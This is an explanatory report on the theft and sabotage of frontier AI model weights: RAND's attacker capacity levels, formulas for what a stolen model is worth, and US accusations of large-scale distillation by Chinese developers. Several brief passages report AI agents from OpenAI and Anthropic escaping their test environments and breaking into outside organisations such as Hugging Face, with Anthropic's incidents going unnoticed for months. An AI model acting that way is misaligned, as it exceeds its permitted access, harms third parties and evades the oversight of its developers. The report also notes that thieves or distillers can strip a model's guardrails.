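# Theft and sabotage of frontier AI models and training clusters: what attackers gain and who bears the economic damage

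## What do attackers target in frontier AI, and who are they?

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial-intelligence systems. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them on very large groups of specialised computers with help from many outside suppliers. Governments, criminals and commercial rivals all have reasons to break in. They may want to steal a finished model, tamper with one still in development or stop the work. The break-in itself may cost the developer much less than what others later do with what was stolen. The main economic question about such attacks is how far this is true.

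### The parts of a model

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical values, set in training, that represent what the model knows. At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the model produces gibberish. The computers then give it a piece of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across an enormous body of text. The weights stay fixed once the developer stops training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means turning a question into numbers, doing arithmetic on them with the weights, and turning the result back into words.

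*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on government approval of frontier AI, describes a model's weights as sitting in "what amounts to a single computer file". The file contains only numbers, so nobody could learn French grammar or chemistry by reading it. But a copy works exactly as well as the original, and anyone who has one and suitable hardware can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, remains the standard work on the subject and puts frontier models in the terabytes.

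Source code is the instructions that programmers write and can read, including the programs that train and run the model. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make one developer's models better or cheaper than another's, and they can be worth stealing on their own. A model's architecture is the structure its weights fit into, which engineers choose before training begins.

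RAND concentrates on the weights because they are produced from all the other inputs. A rival needs computing power, data and techniques to build a model from scratch, but it can use a stolen one with only the computing power for inference and the architecture, which it may be able to work out from the weights. The weights are also easier to guard than the rest. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and any of them can memorize it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

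None of this applies to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so guarding a particular copy has no point. Theft matters for closed models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned scientific assessment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

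### Clusters, copies and suppliers

A training cluster is the set of machines on which a developer trains a model. It combines many accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that training requires, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) with storage and a fast network so that they can all work on one model. RAND estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years, meaning that a single GPU would have needed thousands of years. Machines fail during long runs, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of the training from which an interrupted run can resume. A thief who steals a checkpoint gets a model without paying for the training already done.

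The number of copies of the weights grows when training ends. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts training with inference, when the model answers requests. During training, the weights keep changing and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. For inference, the developer keeps fixed copies loaded on many machines for long periods, often in data centres that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. The developer still controls the software there, but not the building or the hardware. Jain and colleagues are proposing a defence for inference and so have reason to stress its dangers, but it is hard to dispute that a popular model has to be in many places at once. Developers can partly reduce the risk by restricting most people and programs that use the weights to narrow channels that make copying difficult, because most of them don't need to read the whole file.

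Cloud companies are one part of the AI supply chain, the outside software, hardware, data, computing services and contractors that a developer depends on. Some suppliers hold a developer's confidential information, and others provide code that goes straight into its systems. A few are so dominant that nearly every developer uses them. Jain and colleagues, for example, cite a figure of about 92 per cent for Nvidia's share of the accelerator market.

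### Copying, altering, making unavailable

An attacker who gets into any of these places can copy what is there, alter it, or make it unavailable to its owner, and the consequences differ by target.

| Target | Copying | Altering | Making unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The attacker can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring | The model behaves differently for everyone who relies on it | The service stops until the developer restores another copy |
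| Training cluster | Checkpoints, code, data and research notes leave with the attacker | A tampered run produces a model its developer did not intend | Training halts and costly hardware stands idle |
| Suppliers | The attacker obtains what the supplier holds on its customers | A tampered product carries the change into customers' systems | Every developer that depends on the supplier loses the service |

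Most published work on frontier AI security deals with the top left-hand cell. RAND (2024) limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and noted that the integrity and availability of models were important but outside its scope. Its ratings of attackers are therefore a guide to how hard it is to steal a model, but a poor guide to how hard it is to corrupt it or take it offline.

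Any of these acts can cause two kinds of damage. Direct damage is the loss that the compromise itself causes, which includes the cost of response and rebuilding, any ransom, and the interruption of service. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, suffered direct damage in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into its systems. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Hugging Face then had to carry out forensic analysis and patch those systems.

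Indirect damage is loss that arises only through a further act or decision, regardless of its size or who bears it. If a rival runs a stolen model as a cheap service and takes the developer's customers, the loss is indirect because it would not have occurred had the thief left the file unused. The loss from customers who leave in alarm after a breach is also indirect, which makes the category a wide one.

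### Five sizes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations | Defence meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1 |
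| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
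| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The scale rates individual operations, so one intelligence service may run OC4 operations routinely and an OC5 operation only rarely. RAND says that the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars to spend but already has access. RAND puts such insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against other OC3 attackers.

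The scale is based on 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws to suppliers, bribery and physical seizure. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and used their views to score each vector for each capacity. A score of 1 means that a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and a score of 5 means a chance above 80 per cent. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker usefully closer to the weights, even if it does not obtain them. Getting a recruit hired by the target, for example, scores 1 for the three lower capacities, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Only states can use some eight to twelve of the vectors, though the exact count varies between passages of the report.

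Each security level means protection against attackers of the matching capacity, so a company at SL3 should withstand a criminal syndicate or a rogue employee. RAND assigns each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers could realistically use the attack it blocks. It offers the levels as benchmarks and warns against treating them as a formal standard. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a frontier developer, because SL4 is the first level meant to protect against states. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta describes SL3 as enough to deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers but perhaps not a sophisticated operation backed by a country such as China.

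The numbers deserve more trust at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but diverged about OC4 and OC5, where much of the evidence is secret. The budgets may also understate what states can do, since an agency that already owns its tools and infrastructure pays little extra for one more operation. The scale dates from 2024 and counts human effort. The accidental breach of Hugging Face involved three models and took only hours, according to Gallagher and colleagues. If AI systems do more of an attacker's work, small groups may manage operations that the table assigns to large ones, and its headcounts will go out of date first.

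### What the attackers want

Attackers' motives are hard to infer from their capacity, since OC3 alone includes extortionists, terrorists, industrial spies and employees with a grudge. There is little public evidence on why anyone would attack an AI developer, so some of what follows is inferred from what each kind of attacker could do with the result of an attack.

Criminal groups mostly want money, and stolen weights are hard to profit from. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post that Banerjee says he wrote hastily, argues that a thief selling public access to a stolen model would struggle to match the original developer's prices because the thief would lack chips and economies of scale. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers unusually good performance for its cost. If he is right, a criminal gang would do better to demand a ransom for staying silent or restoring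 a working system, and it might care more about passwords and customer records than the model.

States and rival companies steal to gain an advantage, so it hardly matters to them that a stolen model is difficult to resell. A government can use the model in its own armed forces or intelligence services without ever selling its output. The main concern in *Certified Safe* is that a well-resourced foreign state could take a highly capable model trained by an American company. A rival developer may also want the model file, or may prefer the know-how behind it, which it can build into its own products while leaving a less obvious trace.

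Attackers who want disruption are a more mixed group, including terrorists, embittered employees and states in a conflict. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among its famous examples of breaches at well-defended organisations, and the best-known attack on that programme was sabotage. RAND also cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States. The same state may want theft and disruption at different times. An agency that entered a training cluster to copy checkpoints could later use the same access to stop the cluster in a crisis.

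### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND does count at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its references are to a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

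A small number of news searches in December 2026 found allegations and warnings but no confirmed theft since then, though so few searches can't rule one out. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his claim and his complaints about lax vetting, but no actual case. RAND gives a top-priority state operation more than an 80% chance of placing a recruit at an ordinary technology company. That makes Coxon's claim plausible, but it isn't evidence that spies are inside these two companies or that they have stolen a model. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters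 could not verify that report, which concerns the companies' vulnerability to theft rather than an actual theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national-security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

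Developers can also overlook events in their own operations. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during the company's own security tests as early as April 2026, with no foreign agency working to hide the traces. Gallagher and colleagues report that Anthropic still found out only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to audit its testing.

The lack of reported thefts is some evidence against theft. Frontier weights are so large that RAND expects unauthorised copying to be easier to detect or prevent than with a smaller file. A thief who published the weights or tried to extort money for them would also probably have drawn attention by now. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against theft by such criminals than against theft by an intelligence service that secretly kept a model for its own use.

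## What is a stolen copy of a frontier model worth?

What a stolen model cost to develop, what the thief gains and what the owner loses can be very different sums, though discussions of theft often mix them up. The thief's gain depends on its own hardware, purposes and alternatives. Suppose an intelligence service copies a model that cost $500 million and uses it only to sort the documents it intercepts. The service gains whatever the better sorting is worth to it, which might be a few million dollars, and the developer still has its model and its customers. The owner's loss depends mainly on what other people do after the theft. If an angry employee posts the same file on the internet, the employee gains nothing, but the developer may lose a large part of its sales.

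### What frontier models cost

The leading American developers rarely say what a particular model cost. The best evidence from 2026 is the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (chips, data centres and power) and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes $2.38 billion of the 2026 total to serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The same calculation gives at least $1.20 billion for the first half of 2025.

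Those billions paid for every model Anthropic worked on in those months, for failed experiments and for the staff's everyday use of Claude. The final training run of a single model costs much less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that this run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both from the summer of 2025. It marks both estimates as speculative. If an accelerator does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, GPT-5's run cost roughly $90 million and Grok 4's roughly $700 million.

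A rational thief would pay no more for a stolen model than it would cost that thief to develop an equal one. Someone who could build the model for $700 million has no reason to spend $800 million stealing it. The model's real value to the thief could be anywhere below that ceiling, and a thief with no use for it should pay nothing. A government that lacks chips and experienced engineers might have to spend several times what OpenAI spent to develop the model, or might fail however much it spent. In that case, the only limit on what it should pay is what it would gain from using the model.

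The ceiling also drops quickly. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. It scores 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. GPT-5, less than six months older, scores 150, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as many operations as training GPT-5, or about $8 million on the conversion above. That figure excludes Moonshot's research, and a cheap run can rely on work that others paid for, for example through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Still, by January anyone who wanted roughly GPT-5's general ability could download it, so the cost of building such a model from scratch no longer mattered to a thief.

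### A formula for the thief's gain

A better starting point is how much more a thief can do with the stolen model than with the best free one. The formula below uses assumed numbers to illustrate this, and it counts only the gain from running the model.

Value of use = advantage per accelerator-hour over the best free model × accelerators available × hours until free models catch up

Suppose an accelerator produces work worth $3 an hour with the best open-weight model and $4 an hour with the stolen one. The thief gains only the $1 difference, because the other $3 was available without stealing anything. If open-weight models catch up after four months, or 2,920 hours, a thief with 10,000 accelerators gains $1 × 10,000 × 2,920, or about $29 million. The gain is about $2.9 billion with 1,000,000 accelerators and $292,000 with 100.

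This is why a large state gains more than a criminal gang from the same file. At $1 per accelerator-hour for four months, a thief who was sure of success would need about 340 accelerators to recover the $1 million budget RAND assigns to a major criminal group, 3,400 to recover the $10 million it assigns to a leading state-sponsored group, and 340,000 to recover the $1 billion it assigns to a state's top-priority operation. At even odds of success, these numbers double.

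A stolen model is also worth more to a thief who already owns accelerators. Renting 10,000 of them for four months at $2 an hour each costs $58 million, twice the gain from the theft. A state that already runs an open-weight model on its own chips can switch to the stolen one at almost no extra cost, but a gang that rents chips to run the stolen model has to earn back the whole rent. This is consistent with Banerjee's argument that a thief would struggle to sell a stolen model's services at the developer's prices.

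The formula compares the stolen model with a free one, but many attackers could also just pay for the newest closed model. For routine office work, theft would save them little more than the fee. The free model is the right comparison for people whom the developer would refuse or catch, and for governments that can't let an American company read their questions. These users also gain most from escaping the developer's control. A thief can even train away the model's built-in guardrails, as Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, points out in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview.

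### How much better than free?

The $1 is an assumption, and the true figure must vary widely between tasks. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and compared its scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 got 96 per cent right and DeepSeek 90 per cent. On a test of converting programs from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44 per cent. A thief would therefore have gained little from stealing GPT-5.5 to answer science questions, but much more from stealing it to write software.

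If a stolen model and a free one can both do a job, the free one may be the better choice. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, compared costs on computer-security tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are list prices, which include the seller's margin, so they reflect the hardware time only roughly. But a thief with a fixed number of accelerators would probably give such work to the free model and keep the stolen one for jobs that the free model can't do.

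The $1 figure may also be too low. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or almost $7 of sales for each dollar spent. At $2 an accelerator-hour, that is about $14 of sales an hour, from customers who could have used an open-weight model instead. They were paying partly for reliability, support and a supplier they could sue, which a thief can't offer. But a state that uses the model internally doesn't need to offer them. If the model's work is worth $10 an hour more to that state than a free model's work, every result above grows tenfold.

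### Heavier inference

The number of accelerators matters more if each task keeps them busy for longer. In 2024 Nevo called the computing needed to run a stolen model negligible, at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Since then, the number of tokens used per task has become more of a problem than the price of each. Developers now get better results by letting a model work through a problem at length, and a single hard task can take millions of tokens.

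The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights could become less valuable as developers use more inference on each task. He supposes that training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grows a hundredfold. By his rule of thumb, ten times the inference improves a model about as much as five times the training compute, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 25 times as much training. The stolen weights contain none of that improvement, so the thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which by Ord's figures was falling about fourfold a year. The thief still has to pay for the extra inference on every task, and using the model as widely as the leading models are used today would cost much more than training it.

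Under the formula, the thief's 10,000 accelerators would complete a hundredth as many tasks. The stolen model's advantage over a free model could also shrink, because open-weight models can work at length too, so a thief could have got part of the improvement by giving a free model more time.

Ord's conclusion depends on training compute levelling off, which has only partly happened. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as many operations to train as GPT-4, but that Grok 4 took about 24 times as many. Anthropic's accounts also fit badly with a shift from training to deployment. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic says it had too little compute to meet demand and because its research bill includes inference run by its own staff.

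Developers may also use the extra inference during training. Ord treats this as a separate scenario, in which a developer has a strong model work at length on many problems, keeps the best solutions and trains the next model on them. He calls the consequences for governance more ambiguous, but the consequence for theft seems fairly clear. The new weights contain the gains from that inference, so a thief gets them without paying for it. More inference of this sort therefore makes the weights more valuable.

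Even if training compute had levelled off, Ord's argument would apply only to thieves who want to use the model on a large scale. A thief could do some kinds of harm with very few copies. AISI had models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a task it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500, which is within the $10,000 that RAND assigns to a lone professional hacker. The simulated network had no active defenders. A thief would also need enough accelerators to hold the whole model in memory, but not enough to serve millions of customers. The formula is a poor guide to such cases, because the damage to victims may be unrelated to the number of accelerator-hours used.

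### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen copy's advantage shrinks as free alternatives improve, and the advantage in the formula is zero once an open-weight model matches the copy. The usual way to estimate how long that takes is to find an open-weight model and an older closed model that do equally well on the same tests, and count the months between their release dates.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of around three months, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

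AISI's own tests cover only computer security. In July 2026 it estimated that open models lagged closed ones in this field by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer tests. In October Epoch AI estimated a computer security lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag had widened again.

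A model's measured lag depends a good deal on who chose the tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months older. CAISI, which picked its tests before seeing any results and included some that were not public, found a lag of about eight months. Developers can choose tests that suit their models and train towards public ones. A thief cares about performance on the thief's own tasks, which no developer has prepared for, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide. The lag also varies by model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

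The table applies some of these estimates to the formula, still at $1 an hour.

| Estimate | Lag | Gain with 10,000 accelerators | Gain with 1,000,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025, general ability | About 3 months | $22 million | $2.2 billion |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general ability | 4 months | $29 million | $2.9 billion |
| AISI, July 2026, computer security | 4 to 7 months | $29 million to $51 million | $2.9 billion to $5.1 billion |
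| Epoch AI, October 2026, computer security | 6 to 7 months | $44 million to $51 million | $4.4 billion to $5.1 billion |
| CAISI, May 2026, general ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | $58 million | $5.8 billion |

The formula makes the results too high by keeping the advantage at $1 until the day the free models catch up, whereas in practice they close the gap gradually. If the advantage shrank steadily to zero, each figure would be half as large. A thief who takes a model two months after its release also misses those two months, and getting the model to run well on unfamiliar hardware takes more time.

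Stealing a model before its release would instead increase the thief's gain. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better models internally than their Chinese competitors, and that American companies tend to take months to release a model. Comparing release dates leaves out those months. If a thief got the weights two months before release, a four-month lead would become a six-month lead, and the gain with 10,000 accelerators would rise from $29 million to $44 million.

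The average lag can also mislead, because a model stolen just after a sudden advance could stay ahead for longer. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in computer-security ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated network attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

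In August 2024, Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model is worth less because a better one will soon replace it. Nevo said it depends on what the attacker wants. In a competition between countries, replacement does reduce the model's value somewhat, but theft could still bring "years of advantage" over where the attacker would otherwise have been. A country whose own developers are years behind can now download a model that is only months behind, if it has the hardware, so theft no longer saves it years in general ability. Nevo's claim still makes sense for abilities that no open-weight model has reached. It would apply to general ability again if companies stopped publishing strong models, because a country that depends on those models would be left with what it could build itself.

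Nevo was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, and said that in that case he didn't much care if the developer had a more capable model a few months later. He is right that a newer closed model doesn't make the stolen one less dangerous. But once a free model of equal ability is available, the thief could do the same harm without stealing anything. Theft therefore adds to this danger mainly in the months before free models catch up, when potential victims have also had the least time to prepare.

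### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the work a model does while it is ahead. A thief could also use those months to build a successor. The training method that Forethought describes, in which a strong model produces solutions for the next one to learn from, would also work with a stolen model. Ord illustrates how far this can go with AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It searched through many possible moves to find better ones than it would have chosen without searching, learned to choose those moves directly, and then repeated the process from its improved level. If a thief's successor turned out better than anything the thief could have made with an open-weight model, it would stay ahead for longer than the stolen model. Only an attacker with a training cluster and capable engineers could do this, and nobody has shown how large the benefit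 would be.

A thief can also study the model. A paying customer of a closed model sees only its answers, but a thief can examine and change the weights, the numbers that produce those answers, and can run any test without leaving a record at the developer. AISI notes that some kinds of safety research need access to the weights. The same access would help a rival work out how the developer designed the model, or look for weaknesses in its safeguards that the developer's public service may share. Developers often carry designs over from one model to the next, so some of this knowledge would stay useful after the model was out of date. But the weights don't record how the developer trained them, so a rival that wanted the training methods would do better to steal the research notes.

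States may also steal a model to end a rival's lead. If the rival's armed forces have a model that plans operations better than anyone else's, a state that steals it can end that advantage even if it runs the copy on only a few thousand accelerators and earns nothing from it. This benefit has no market price and grows little with the amount of hardware, so the formula leaves it out. It can also exceed the model's development cost, since a government that fears for its security and can't build an equal model in time has no cheaper way to get one.

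## What can an attacker gain without taking the weights?

An attacker can get much of what a closed model offers without stealing its weights. A rival company can train its own model on the closed model's answers, a departing engineer can take knowledge of how it was built, and a criminal can use the model through somebody else's account. For anyone who can use one of these routes, the value formula overstates the gain from theft, because the weights are worth only what they add to what the cheaper route provides.

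### How distillation works

Distillation is ordinary next-word training on text that a stronger model wrote. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to predict them. Someone who wants a student that can repair software would have the teacher repair thousands of faulty programs, discard the repairs that don't work, and train the student on the rest. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades to train the student.

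A student model learns only from what the teacher model's answers show. A worked solution to a maths problem teaches it more than a bare number because it can imitate each step. Distillers therefore value a model's written-out reasoning, called its chain of thought, and developers such as OpenAI hide most of it from customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a claim by the security company Xint that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move such reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

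Distillation doesn't give the student the teacher's weights or architecture, or much knowledge of subjects the distiller never asked about. The distiller also needs a reasonably strong starting model and accelerators to train it on. The student doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards either, because the distiller can leave every refusal out of the training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar point in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He was worried about losing guardrails that keep answers politically neutral, but a distiller could leave out refusals to help with weapons in the same way.

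A distiller can't learn from a model until its developer gives customers access, so the student model starts late. But the student can also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, much as AlphaGo Zero improved by playing Go, and it is then no longer limited to its teacher's level. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". That would be true only of a developer that did nothing but distil.

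### The accusations against six Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is addressed mainly to American developers and puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table gives the main allegations.

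| Company | Period | American models | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing and legal work in its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and many others | Software engineering and maths in its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
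| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering in its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and independent work on tasks in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Billions of tokens over millions of requests come to roughly a thousand tokens per request, or a page or two of text. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, and the agencies say the companies cut their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. Training Kimi K2.5 took about $8 million of computing by the earlier conversion, so the teacher's answers are a minor expense for a company that already trains large models.

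The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. This is puzzling, because at anything like list prices, a few billion tokens would barely change that figure. The agencies may mean what American developers spent on the models that produced the data. A better reason to distrust the $5.6 million is that DeepSeek itself said it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, as the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes. The report also cites outside analysts who put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

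National Herald found more technical detail in the advisory than in earlier American allegations. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objects in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence. The lists of models and abilities are specific enough that they could be shown to be wrong, which gives them some weight as evidence, but they don't let an outsider check who sent the requests.

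Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 during a period that ended in mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, months after R1 first appeared. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used this data only in the last few weeks of work, when the model was largely finished. The data could still have improved the model a good deal, because developers often teach a model to reason and write software late in training.

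The agencies' weakest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens are a small share. But a little excellent data can matter more than its volume suggests, so the token count doesn't disprove the claim. Settling it would require training the same student model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results.

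Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said earlier in 2026 that companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled their models on a wide scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios's April memo, which mentions tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The developers can see the traffic on their own services, so their claims of large-scale copying are credible. They know much less about how much the copying helped their rivals, and they have a commercial interest in attributing rivals' progress to it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July, outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some credited the model's technical innovations.

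Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and National Herald got no immediate response from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. China's Commerce Ministry responded instead. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls the accusation baseless, describes distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and says American developers have distilled Chinese models too. The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the developers' terms of use. Chinese open-weight models are free to download, usually under permissive licences, so distilling one isn't the same as getting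 round a ban on access to a closed model.

Developers can make distillation less profitable without stopping it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, which include giving suspected distillers shorter reasoning and quietly switching them to a weaker model. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers. Developers also can't take back answers that a distiller has already saved.

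A successful defence against distillation would also make the weights more tempting to steal. Several of the six companies publish their weights, so if the agencies are right, distillation helps explain why open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Blocking distillation could lengthen that lag, and a stolen model would stay ahead of the open-weight ones for longer.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

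While distillers copy what a model does, other attackers want to know how its developer built it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's earlier work on weights to algorithmic insights, which they divide into techniques for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it well. An insight can be a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that takes two sentences to explain, and its size has little to do with its value. Experts at RAND's workshop thought the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

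That makes insights much harder to contain than weights. Limiting how much data can leave the developer's servers makes it harder to steal weights, which are huge files, but doesn't stop someone from passing on an insight that fits in a sentence. The same technique may appear in a program and a slide deck, and be known to 50 engineers who need it for their work. Outsiders can also infer some insights from the finished product. Once OpenAI sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, competitors knew that the approach worked.

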